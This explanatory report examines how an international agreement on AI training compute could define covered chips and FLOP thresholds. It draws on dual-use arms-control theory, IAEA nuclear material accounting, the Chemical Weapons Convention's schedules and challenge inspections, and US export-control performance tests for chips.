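# Defining and verifying dual-use inputs in international AI compute agreements

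## What an agreement on AI training compute would have to define

An international agreement on AI training compute is a proposed form of arms control in which states would limit, or at least report to one another, the computing power ("compute") used to build AI systems. No such agreement is in force, although the United States and China put forward proposals and held talks in 2026. Researchers have drafted treaty texts and designed ways to check compliance, and several governments have defined AI chips or very large models in their own laws.

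An agreement on AI training compute is hard to draft because the hardware is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A data centre that answers customers' questions for a bank can also sort satellite photographs for an army, and the building looks the same from outside. Drafters therefore have to state which hardware and which computations the agreement covers, and give each party a way to check the others.

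### Chips, clusters and operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. Inference is using a trained model to produce outputs without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and developers do both on AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel. A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work together on one task. A cluster's workload is the program it is running.

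A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while computing speed is the number of FLOP a chip or cluster can perform each second, written FLOP/s. The two are easy to confuse, and writers in the field use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either one, so a treaty would need to define which quantity each term refers to.

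A common unit of chip speed is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one NVIDIA H100, which is 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, meaning the chip stores each number in 16 bits. The reference page *peak flops* derives this figure by multiplying the chip's 528 tensor cores (circuits for multiplying grids of numbers) by the 1,024 operations each performs per clock cycle and the 1.83 billion cycles per second. At 32-bit precision, on its vector units, the H100 reaches only 66.9 trillion FLOP/s. NVIDIA also doubles the 16-bit figure for a mode called structured sparsity, in which two of every four values are zero and need no arithmetic. These speeds are all defensible, but the highest is about thirty times the lowest, so a definition that omits the precision or the treatment of sparsity is open to dispute.

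A hypothetical site shows how the units fit together. Suppose that an unmarked data centre holds 20,000 H100-equivalents and has three customers: a company that runs a chatbot, a national weather service and a defence contractor. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the site achieves 40% of its theoretical speed. If the operator put every chip on one training run, the sums would be these:

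- 20,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- 10^25 FLOP ÷ (7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

EU law uses 10^25 FLOP as a threshold for large models. The time needed to reach that total depends on the assumed utilisation. The run takes between 19 and 20 days at 30% and just under 12 days at 50%. It also depends on the size of the site, and a tenth of the chips would take about 146 days. A limit on FLOP would apply equally to the fast run and the slow run, while a limit on FLOP/s could permit the small cluster and forbid the large one, regardless of what either was computing.

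### Why compute

Interest in compute arises because models themselves are difficult to inspect. Arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI systems have no comparable test for harmful outcomes before they occur. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, does not yet produce evidence that all experts, let alone rival governments, would accept.

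The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* shares that judgement of interpretability and names compute as one of the most promising things to verify, for five technical reasons. Developers need very large amounts of it to build the most capable models. Clusters of that size are physical, so they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Suppliers can withhold chips, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy. Inspectors can count operations, memory and the connections between devices. Finally, few companies hold or make the hardware. According to the board, one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

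The supply chain is narrow at other points too. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and that only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips' circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens AI chips to nuclear material because both are dual-use, expensive, countable and made by a concentrated industry.

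Compute is still only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what worry governments. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control, Daley (2026) describes two ways the proxy can fail. Better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same number of operations, so a run that complies with the limit may produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by computing for longer at inference, without a new training run. Daley defends training compute as a near-term object of verification because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. That is a good argument for starting with compute, but any number in the agreement would need revision as methods improve.

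### Three decisions

Whatever its political aim, an agreement has to define what the covered input is, which systems are covered, and how the parties check compliance. Daley's reference case includes all three. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, and would prohibit any run above that amount that was undeclared or unmonitored.

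The covered input is the hardware or computation to which the rules apply. Drafters have to specify which chips count, which is hard to do in general terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty, defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and adds in brackets that an annex would need to be more precise. Manufacturers could dispute whether a chip was designed "primarily" for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialised AI accelerators and set aside consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. They leave open whether someone could use those to violate an agreement, a gap that would remain in any agreement with the same scope.

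A covered system is a model or training run that falls within the rules. The usual unit is total FLOP, and the difficulty is deciding what to include in the total. A developer might split a run across several firms or countries, or train an existing model further, so the agreement has to specify whether the parts add up to one run. It also has to specify who does the counting. The operator of the example data centre knows how many chip-hours each customer bought, but may not know what the customer did with them.

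To check compliance, the parties need instruments, records and inspectors, and they must also decide how much doubt to tolerate. Daley recalls the negotiations of early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement about acceptable risk, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Negotiators on compute would similarly have to decide how large an undeclared run the system must be able to catch, with what probability and how soon.

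### Four ways to draw the line

Drafters can separate covered from uncovered activity by technical property, quantity, declared purpose or user. Most real agreements would combine these criteria, but an inspector has to check different things for each one, and the example data centre is treated differently depending on which is used.

An agreement could define the hardware it covers by technical properties, such as speed, memory and the bandwidth of its connections. Anyone with a sample chip can test these properties without guessing at the owner's intentions. This definition would cover all 20,000 chips in the example, including those used to forecast rain, but it cannot establish what a chip is used for. Some manufacturers sell chips specialised for inference, which drafters might hope to exempt as harmless. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*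 (2025), owners could probably repurpose existing inference chips for training without much effort, and an exemption would be credible only for chips that are especially bad at training.

A line drawn by quantity covers everything above a set number. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible, expressed in either FLOP or FLOP/s. A 10^25 FLOP training run in the example data centre would count in full whether the chatbot company or the defence contractor had ordered it. The inspector does not have to judge whether the purpose is military, but still has to establish whether the chips were training a model or serving an existing one, and whether anyone had split one large run into several small ones.

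Purpose is the most natural basis for defining what to restrict in a dual-use technology, but it has the worst record. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms manufacture after the First World War, and the Allies told their inspectors to distinguish general-purpose machinery from machinery "especially intended for the manufacture of war material". The online appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) reports that many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, and that the firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under cover of railway work. Inspectors had to keep returning without notice to see whether a factory had switched to military production. Germany tolerated these inspections because it had lost the war, a condition that would not hold between the United States and China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the use of AI in a particular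 sector, such as the military, as something verifiers might one day confirm. It also cautions that the simpler devices that could be added to existing chips, such as tamper-detecting power meters, reveal nothing about the content of a computation.

The remaining option is to check who is using the hardware. A cloud company could verify its customers' identities, as banks do, and refuse or report some of them. This would identify the defence contractor immediately, but it would miss the chatbot company if that company later sold its model to an army. It also fails when organisations run chips on their own premises, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes some do, because there is no provider to check them. Designers of agreements seem to prefer tracking hardware to checking users. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations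 and two include identity checks by compute providers.

### Distinguishability and integration

An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to find a military weakness. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare largely for this reason, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their argument to AI. An ideal check would reveal only whether a state was complying. How far real checks fall short of this depends on the technology. To explain why, Vaynman and Volpe treat dual use as a matter of degree along two dimensions.

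Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- physical characteristics (a battleship has armour and heavy guns that a freighter lacks);
- development pathways, meaning whether military and civilian versions come out of the same equipment and techniques;
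- deployment patterns;
- the speed with which an owner can convert a civilian asset into a military one.

Where distinguishability is low a state can cheat in plain sight, so its rivals need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections.

Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both the military and the civilian economy, and it determines how much monitoring reveals. Its two measures are the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread. An inspector who examines a widely used technology may learn about other weapons built on it or about forces stationed beside it. Inspecting civilian sites also reveals secrets. A tour of a commercial drone factory shows how many military drones a country could build in a war, and it exposes trade secrets to foreign competitors. Inspecting a niche technology reveals much less, because little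 else depends on it.

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies' characteristics changed over time, so the dataset has 29 episodes, each rated high or low on both dimensions. The table counts the episodes and agreements for each combination of ratings.

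| | Low integration (niche) | High integration (widespread) |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles. 2 episodes, agreements in both. Example: long-range rockets after 1970 | Exposure is the obstacle. 16 episodes, agreements in all. Example: warships |
| **Low distinguishability** | Detection is the obstacle. 6 episodes, agreements in 3. Example: nuclear technology | "Dead zone". 5 episodes, an agreement in 1. Example: drones after 2006 |

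The bottom right-hand cell, the dead zone, is the hardest because low distinguishability means inspectors need more access, while high integration makes that access more damaging. With a niche technology, states can solve the detection problem by letting inspectors in, as they did for nuclear power. With a widespread but recognisable one, they can keep inspectors out and rely on their own satellites and spies, but neither option is available in the dead zone.

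Two cases show prospects for agreement changing as a single technology changed, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of different weapons. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. American analysts could tell them apart, so the United States no longer demanded inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. For satellites, agreement became harder over time. Early satellites had obvious purposes, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty contained no verification provisions. By the late 1970s, a craft that could dock with a satellite to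 repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons ended without an agreement.

The authors score 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. These scores call for some caution because the authors rated both the technologies and the outcomes, and they acknowledge that politics and the balance of power also matter. The dataset supports the theory's claim about distinguishability better than its claim about integration. States reached agreements in all 18 episodes with high distinguishability and in only 4 of the 11 with low distinguishability. The separate effect of integration rests mainly on those 11 episodes, where the evidence is thin. Chemical weapons and modern biotechnology have identical ratings (low distinguishability, low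 military integration, high civilian integration), yet the authors place chemical weapons among the niche technologies and biotechnology in the dead zone. The chemical weapons agreement includes intrusive inspections, while the biological weapons agreement has no verification protocol. Either placement is arguable, but the ratings alone do not determine where a mixed case belongs, and AI hardware may be such a case.

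### Where AI chips fall

Vaynman and Volpe left chips out of their dataset because a chip is a component, not a weapon. But their appendix includes a "quick coding" of excluded technologies, which rates both semiconductors and high-performance computers low on distinguishability and high on integration, which puts both in the dead zone. They warn against reading much into the absence of treaties on these technologies, because states have so far had little reason to want any.

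Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about arms control for AI as a whole. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in code that no government would show to a rival, and they suggest that states might do better to agree on behaviour than to limit capabilities. *The Manhattan Trap* uses their theory to reach a similar conclusion, that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

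Dasdan (2025) goes further in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, arguing that military and civilian AI cannot be separated at all. Because both use the same models, training techniques and hardware, he argues, a ban on military AI that left civilian AI alone would be "structurally impossible". He contrasts this with nuclear technology, where power stations use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. He also claims that AI development cannot be verified because it takes place in software. This is a preliminary, single-author paper written with disclosed AI assistance, and Dasdan asserts these claims more than he demonstrates them.

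Its premise is nonetheless hard to fault for hardware. A cluster that trains models for a defence ministry can use the same chips and the same sort of building as a commercial one, and an operator can convert one into the other by loading a different program. The argument is weaker when it infers from this inseparability that an agreement is impossible. Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology as indistinguishable on all four attributes, since a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for a bomb, yet states built an inspection system for it. The claim that AI development is unobservable also fits the copying of a finished model far better than a training run on thousands of chips, which needs a large building with power and cooling.

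Daley places training clusters "uneasily between the cases" of missile silos and biotechnology. They are large and depend on a narrow supply chain, which makes them easier to monitor. But one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at the same time. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and workload details. These could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

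The choice of what to limit therefore determines what inspectors must be able to distinguish. If an agreement forbids military training runs, they must tell military from civilian work in the one setting where the two are most alike. If it limits all training runs above a certain size, the inseparability argument is much weaker, because inspectors only have to tell a large training run from everything else a cluster might be doing. Whether they can do so is a technical question that evidence can help answer. Integration remains a problem under either rule. In the example data centre, a size limit would make the contractor's purpose irrelevant, but the contractor would still object to a foreign inspector reading the logs. Daley proposes designing monitoring to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected party verify what left the building. Whether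 anyone can do this against a capable state is, in his word, "conjecture".

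## How the nuclear and chemical treaties define materials with two uses

Two arms control systems already cover materials with large civilian markets. The nuclear system defines materials by isotope and weight, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, starts from what the owner intends to do with a substance. Inspectors have worked under both for decades, so anyone drafting a compute agreement can study how these approaches have worked in practice.

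### Isotopes and kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states with safeguards agreements do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its 1956 statute defines this material by its physical composition. "Special fissionable material" means plutonium-239, uranium-233 and any uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233 (isotopes are forms of one element with different atomic weights). Uranium counts as enriched when its ratio of those two isotopes to uranium-238 is higher than in natural uranium. "Source material" means natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, from which a state could make special fissionable material. A laboratory can test a sample against either definition without knowing who owns it or why.

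The statute also lets the agency's Board of Governors add materials to both lists, but the Board has sometimes preferred less strict measures. In 1999, for example, it judged that neptunium and americium posed less risk than uranium and plutonium, and the agency asked 39 states for voluntary annual reports on them.

The agency also needs to specify a quantity, because an isotope test alone does not distinguish a gram from a tonne. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This amount allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. Each form of material also has a conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a weapon.

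| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Metal of highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The agency estimates conversion times on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed with dummy components, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. Detection time, the period within which inspectors should notice that material is missing, is based on these estimates. An earlier edition of the glossary, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, makes detection time roughly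 equal to conversion time but allows longer where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material. A store of plutonium metal therefore needs far more frequent checks than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

The agency uses the 20% line to separate uranium that a state could convert for a weapon sooner from uranium that would take longer, although people who compare chips with uranium often treat it as the boundary between peaceful and military material. Uranium below the line still has a significant quantity, and according to the same table, a state could convert it in as little as three months. Plutonium has no equivalent line, apart from an exception for material that is more than 80% plutonium-238. The definition does not depend on the owner's plans, although comprehensive agreements let a state withdraw material from safeguards for permitted military uses such as submarine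 fuel.

Equipment has proved harder to define than material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states, keeps one list of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work and a second list naming ordinary industrial goods that could make a major contribution to a bomb. It added the second list because defining equipment by its design purpose left out too much. Any treaty that defined chips as hardware "designed primarily" for AI would probably need a second list for the same reason.

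### What a balance sheet can detect

Inspectors use material accounting to look for a missing significant quantity. The agency divides each plant into areas, and the operator of each area keeps a ledger of what enters and leaves. At intervals the operator stops to measure what is physically there. The difference between the ledger and the measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

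Suppose a plant separates plutonium from spent fuel. It starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, takes in 800 kg and ships 790 kg, so the ledger shows 50 kg. The operator measures only 45 kg, so 5 kg are unaccounted for.

Whether that gap matters depends on how accurately plutonium in tanks and pipes can be measured. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% for plants of this kind, or 8 kg on 800 kg, so measurement error could easily explain a gap of 5 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept one false alarm in every twenty years without theft, they would raise the alarm at any gap above about 13 kg. A theft of 8 kg, enough for a bomb, would trigger that alarm only about one time in four. The theft would have to be about 26 kg to have a 95% chance of triggering it. In a plant ten times as large, the standard error, the alarm threshold and the theft size needed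 for a 95% chance of an alarm would all be ten times as large.

The agency calls hiding a theft inside this margin "diversion into MUF". Its inspectors add seals, cameras and visits between the yearly measurements. These help, but critics have long doubted, because of the arithmetic, that accounting alone can protect a large reprocessing plant.

Fuel assemblies are different because inspectors can count them. In an area that holds only separate items, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. An operator can still cheat by replacing a real assembly with a dummy, or by borrowing assemblies from another site while the inspectors are present. Inspectors detect dummies with instruments that identify an item by the radiation it emits. They can detect borrowing by matching shipping records between sites or by visiting several sites at once.

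Full accounting of uranium starts when it becomes pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so ore in the ground is not covered. It ends when the agency determines that the material has been consumed or cannot practicably be recovered. Drafters of a chip agreement would have to choose equivalent start and end points in the life of a chip, and the end point would be harder to choose.

### A definition by purpose

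Toxic chemicals have no comparable physical dividing line between military and civilian use. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. Banning every dangerous chemical would have closed much of the chemical industry, but states would have had an incentive to invent new warfare agents if a treaty banned only those it named.

The Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, which avoids both problems. In the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), Article II classes all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only while the "types and quantities" fit those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate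 or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

Article II permits four groups of purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical and other peaceful uses;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The third group matters for compute because permission depends on the purpose rather than the user. An army may own poisonous rocket fuel because it wants the thrust, but a civilian firm that makes the same substance to poison people is breaking the rule. In the example data centre, a similar clause would let the defence contractor run its payroll but forbid the chatbot company from running a prohibited project for an army.

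Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so in practice they rely mostly on the phrase about types and quantities. They can see whether a plastics firm holds a month's supply of phosgene or ten years' supply, and can ask what any excess is for. Article II also covers munitions and equipment "specifically designed" for chemical warfare. A shell with a chamber for liquid is much easier for inspectors to recognize as a weapon than a tank of chemicals.

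### How the schedules make the rule inspectable

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what companies declare and where inspectors go, because no inspectorate could visit every place that holds a toxic chemical. According to the US *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, on the legal database vLex, negotiators chose the listed chemicals for their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial usefulness.

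Schedule 1 lists agents with almost no civilian use, such as sarin, and each state may keep no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. An OPCW (2020) note requires a declaration at least 180 days before work begins at one class of facility that makes them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk.

UK government guidance (2025) gives the amounts at which companies must declare Schedule 2 chemicals. *Thresholds*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives the higher amounts at which a site becomes subject to routine inspection.

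| Category | Example | Declare above, per year | Inspect above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, other | Amiton, a nerve agent first sold as a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

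The tenfold gap between Schedule 2's declaration and inspection thresholds lets inspectors learn about sites that are too small to visit, and it ensures that an expanding plant is on record before it becomes large enough to inspect. A compute agreement could easily do the same. If inspections began at 20,000 H100-equivalents, for instance, owners might have to declare clusters of 2,000 or more.

The rule in the last row of the table is based instead on what a plant could make. Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must be declared because the same reactors and pipes might produce a warfare agent or a precursor. Article II provides the measure of capability that such a rule needs. It defines a plant's production capacity as its nameplate capacity, meaning its output under the best conditions as shown by test runs, or, if that is unavailable, its theoretical design capacity. A compute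 treaty could settle the dispute over a chip's theoretical and achieved speed in the same way, by specifying the test in its text.

The general purpose criterion also covers chemicals that appear on no schedule. Chlorine is the standard example. A waterworks may store tonnes of it, but the same chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the Convention also covers toxins, the poisons that living things produce, as a class, though Schedule 1 names only two, including ricin.

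The nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 tested this arrangement. The attackers used a "Novichok" agent, which was not then on any of the schedules used for inspections. Using it was still illegal because the definition covers any toxic chemical, but states had no routine duty to declare it. They agreed on additions to Schedule 1 in late 2019, and these took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

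Routine inspection has also been more limited than the thresholds might suggest. The American Chemical Society counts over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. These covered just over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared. They were cooperative visits designed to confirm what a declaration contained, not to search for a hidden weapons plant.

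### Sites that nobody declared

Before 1991 the nuclear system had the same weakness. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly verified the nuclear material it had declared. This accounting worked as designed, but it did not cover undeclared material, and Iraq's government was building a secret programme to enrich uranium. Outsiders learned the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers.

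The agency responded in 1993 with reforms intended to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. These led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a second agreement that a state can choose to sign. A state with a protocol reports on parts of the nuclear industry outside ordinary accounting, including uranium mines, exempted material and some kinds of waste. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to more locations and can take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

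With this extra information, the agency can sometimes reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. According to Nuclear Engineering International's report on the agency's 2024 figures, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force, but the agency drew the broader conclusion for only 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The other 45 states had no protocol in force, nearly three decades after the model text appeared.

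The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed inspections of hidden sites from the start. Under Article IX, any member can demand a challenge inspection at any location in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state may protect unrelated secrets, but it may not refuse the inspection. On paper, this power is stronger than its nuclear counterpart because it requires no second agreement and no prior finding by the inspectorate.

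No state had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any state requested the Convention's formal investigation of alleged use. Governments had instead asked for improvised missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. States have made some use of milder procedures. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) concerns a joint request for clarification that France and others submitted under Article IX in March 2026.

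Governments have had occasion to request a challenge inspection. In the Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested one. After the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed suspected weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead. Governments may hold back because a request can expose their intelligence sources, or because a search that finds nothing would clear the accused. Both explanations are plausible and would also apply to an accusation about a hidden data centre.

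Disuse also affects readiness. At the end of May 2025, the OPCW found that 51 member states had not designated an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had provided no record of the radio frequencies inspectors could use.

Syria shows that a state can hide chemical weapons despite inspections. It joined the Convention in 2013, and by 2014 inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons. After his fall in December 2024, the new authorities opened the country to inspectors. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons program, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May inspectors confirmed that dozens of hidden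 munitions had been found, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, and in August Syria began destroying them.

In both Iraq and Syria, the full extent of a hidden programme emerged after the government had lost a war. These two failures show that good accounts of declared sites are poor evidence about undeclared ones, though they cannot show how many other programmes the inspections deterred, which nobody can observe. A compute agreement would have the same problem, and relying on a challenge procedure that governments hesitate to start would be unwise. The agreement would also depend on its members for funding. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, chiefly because of unpaid American dues, and planned to pause operations in December, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing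 budget crisis* (2026).

### How far chips resemble uranium

Chips are usually compared with fissile material because both are expensive, countable and made in few places. Chips are easier to count because they are separate objects. A count of 20,000 registered chips should come to exactly 20,000, whereas measurement error at a reprocessing plant could hide enough plutonium for a bomb. Owners could cheat in ways inspectors already know from fuel assemblies, such as installing dummy boards or trucking in chips from another site for the day of the count. Chips emit no radiation that would identify them, so inspectors would need another way to confirm that they are real, such as a test computation.

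The link between quantity and detection time also applies to chips. The example data centre's 15-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about as long as converting plutonium oxide, and it uses about 293,000 chip-days. But a violator can reach that total with many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer. If inspectors count the chips at fixed intervals and notice any missing chip at the next count, a shorter interval means that the violator must remove more chips to finish in time.

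| Interval between counts | H100-equivalents needed to finish a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|
| 30 days | about 9,750 |
| 90 days | about 3,250 |
| One year | about 800 |

The significant quantity for plutonium is eight kilograms, regardless of how often inspectors visit. For chips, negotiators would have to set the quantity and the inspection interval together, and more frequent counts would let them tolerate larger gaps in the register.

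The calculation assumes that a cheat has to remove the chips, as someone who wants a bomb must take the plutonium out of the plant. The analogy starts to fail because someone who wants a forbidden model can leave every chip in its rack and load a different program. Computation does not consume the chips, so the count is the same before and after the run, and the records show no discrepancy. Uranium, by contrast, changes as it burns in a reactor, and the operator has to record the loss.

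A chip is more like a reactor than like its fuel. The IAEA calls undeclared production at a declared facility "misuse", and gives the example of an operator who secretly puts extra uranium into a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium. Counting the declared fuel would not be enough to detect this, so inspectors also verify the plant's design and examine its operating records. These records include the total heat the reactor has produced, which helps inspectors work out how much plutonium it should contain. Inspectors could similarly use a data centre's electricity records to set an upper limit on how much computing it had done. The records would not show what it had computed, so a compute agreement needs checks on workloads as well as a register.

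The durability of chips also creates a smaller problem with the register. Unlike spent material, a chip would stay registered until it broke or its owner scrapped it. The agreement would need proof of destruction, because chips falsely reported as broken would otherwise become the easiest source for a hidden cluster.

Critics of the analogy, including Dasdan, mainly object that compute has no equivalent of an enrichment level. The objection is sound but weaker than it seems, because the 20% enrichment line marks only a difference in how long material takes to turn into a bomb. The nuclear system's main advantage from physics is that most civilian material can't be turned into a bomb quickly. Reactor fuel needs months of conspicuous processing, whereas an operator can switch a cluster to a prohibited workload almost at once, so a verifier has to catch the run while it is under way.

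Late detection is also worse for compute than for nuclear material. Stolen plutonium remains a few kilograms of metal in one place, and inspectors can demand its return. Once a prohibited training run has finished, the model's owner can copy it to other sites, and taking the chips away would not remove those copies.

The importance of a chip also changes faster than that of fissile material. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on nuclear physics and on designs that have existed for decades, so the agency can leave its table unchanged for years. If better algorithms let developers build the same model with half the computation, the 90-day figure in the table would fall from about 3,250 chips to about 1,625. New generations of hardware, by contrast, make an existing stock of chips less important, since each old chip makes up a smaller share of the world's computing. A limit that counted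 chips would therefore have to specify their speed.

The chemical model supplies some of what the nuclear one lacks, including a test of types and quantities that fits a data centre reasonably well. A weather service that rents ten times the computing its forecasts need should have to explain the surplus, just as a plastics firm should have to explain ten years' supply of phosgene. The schedules are harder to copy. They work because the deadliest agents have almost no commercial use, so a strict limit on them does little harm to industry. The most powerful AI chips, however, are the ones that commercial customers most want. Ranking clusters by size would make more sense than ranking chips by danger. AI computing also has no counterpart to the chemical shell, whose design reveals its purpose.

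A compute agreement could more easily adopt the combination of a broad definition and a list that states can amend. The two-year delay in listing Novichok agents did limited harm because the prohibition did not depend on the list. If a compute agreement covered only the chips named in its annex, a delay of that length could leave a new generation of hardware outside the rules.

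## US export controls: defining AI chips by performance

US export controls define AI chips by performance rather than by model name. A chip that meets certain performance thresholds needs a US licence for export to China, so the rule can cover a new model on the day its maker announces it, and no one has to update an annex. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, wrote the first performance test in October 2022. It has revised the controls repeatedly, often because NVIDIA designed new chips to fall just outside them.

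### Speed and connections

The original test appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It covered a chip that met both of these conditions:

- its connections to other chips, not counting memory, could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), adding both directions together;
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to at least 4,800.

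Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, so the score multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits scores 4,800 at both precisions. The condition on connections singled out chips built to work in large groups. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results, and a chip with slow connections spends more of its time waiting.

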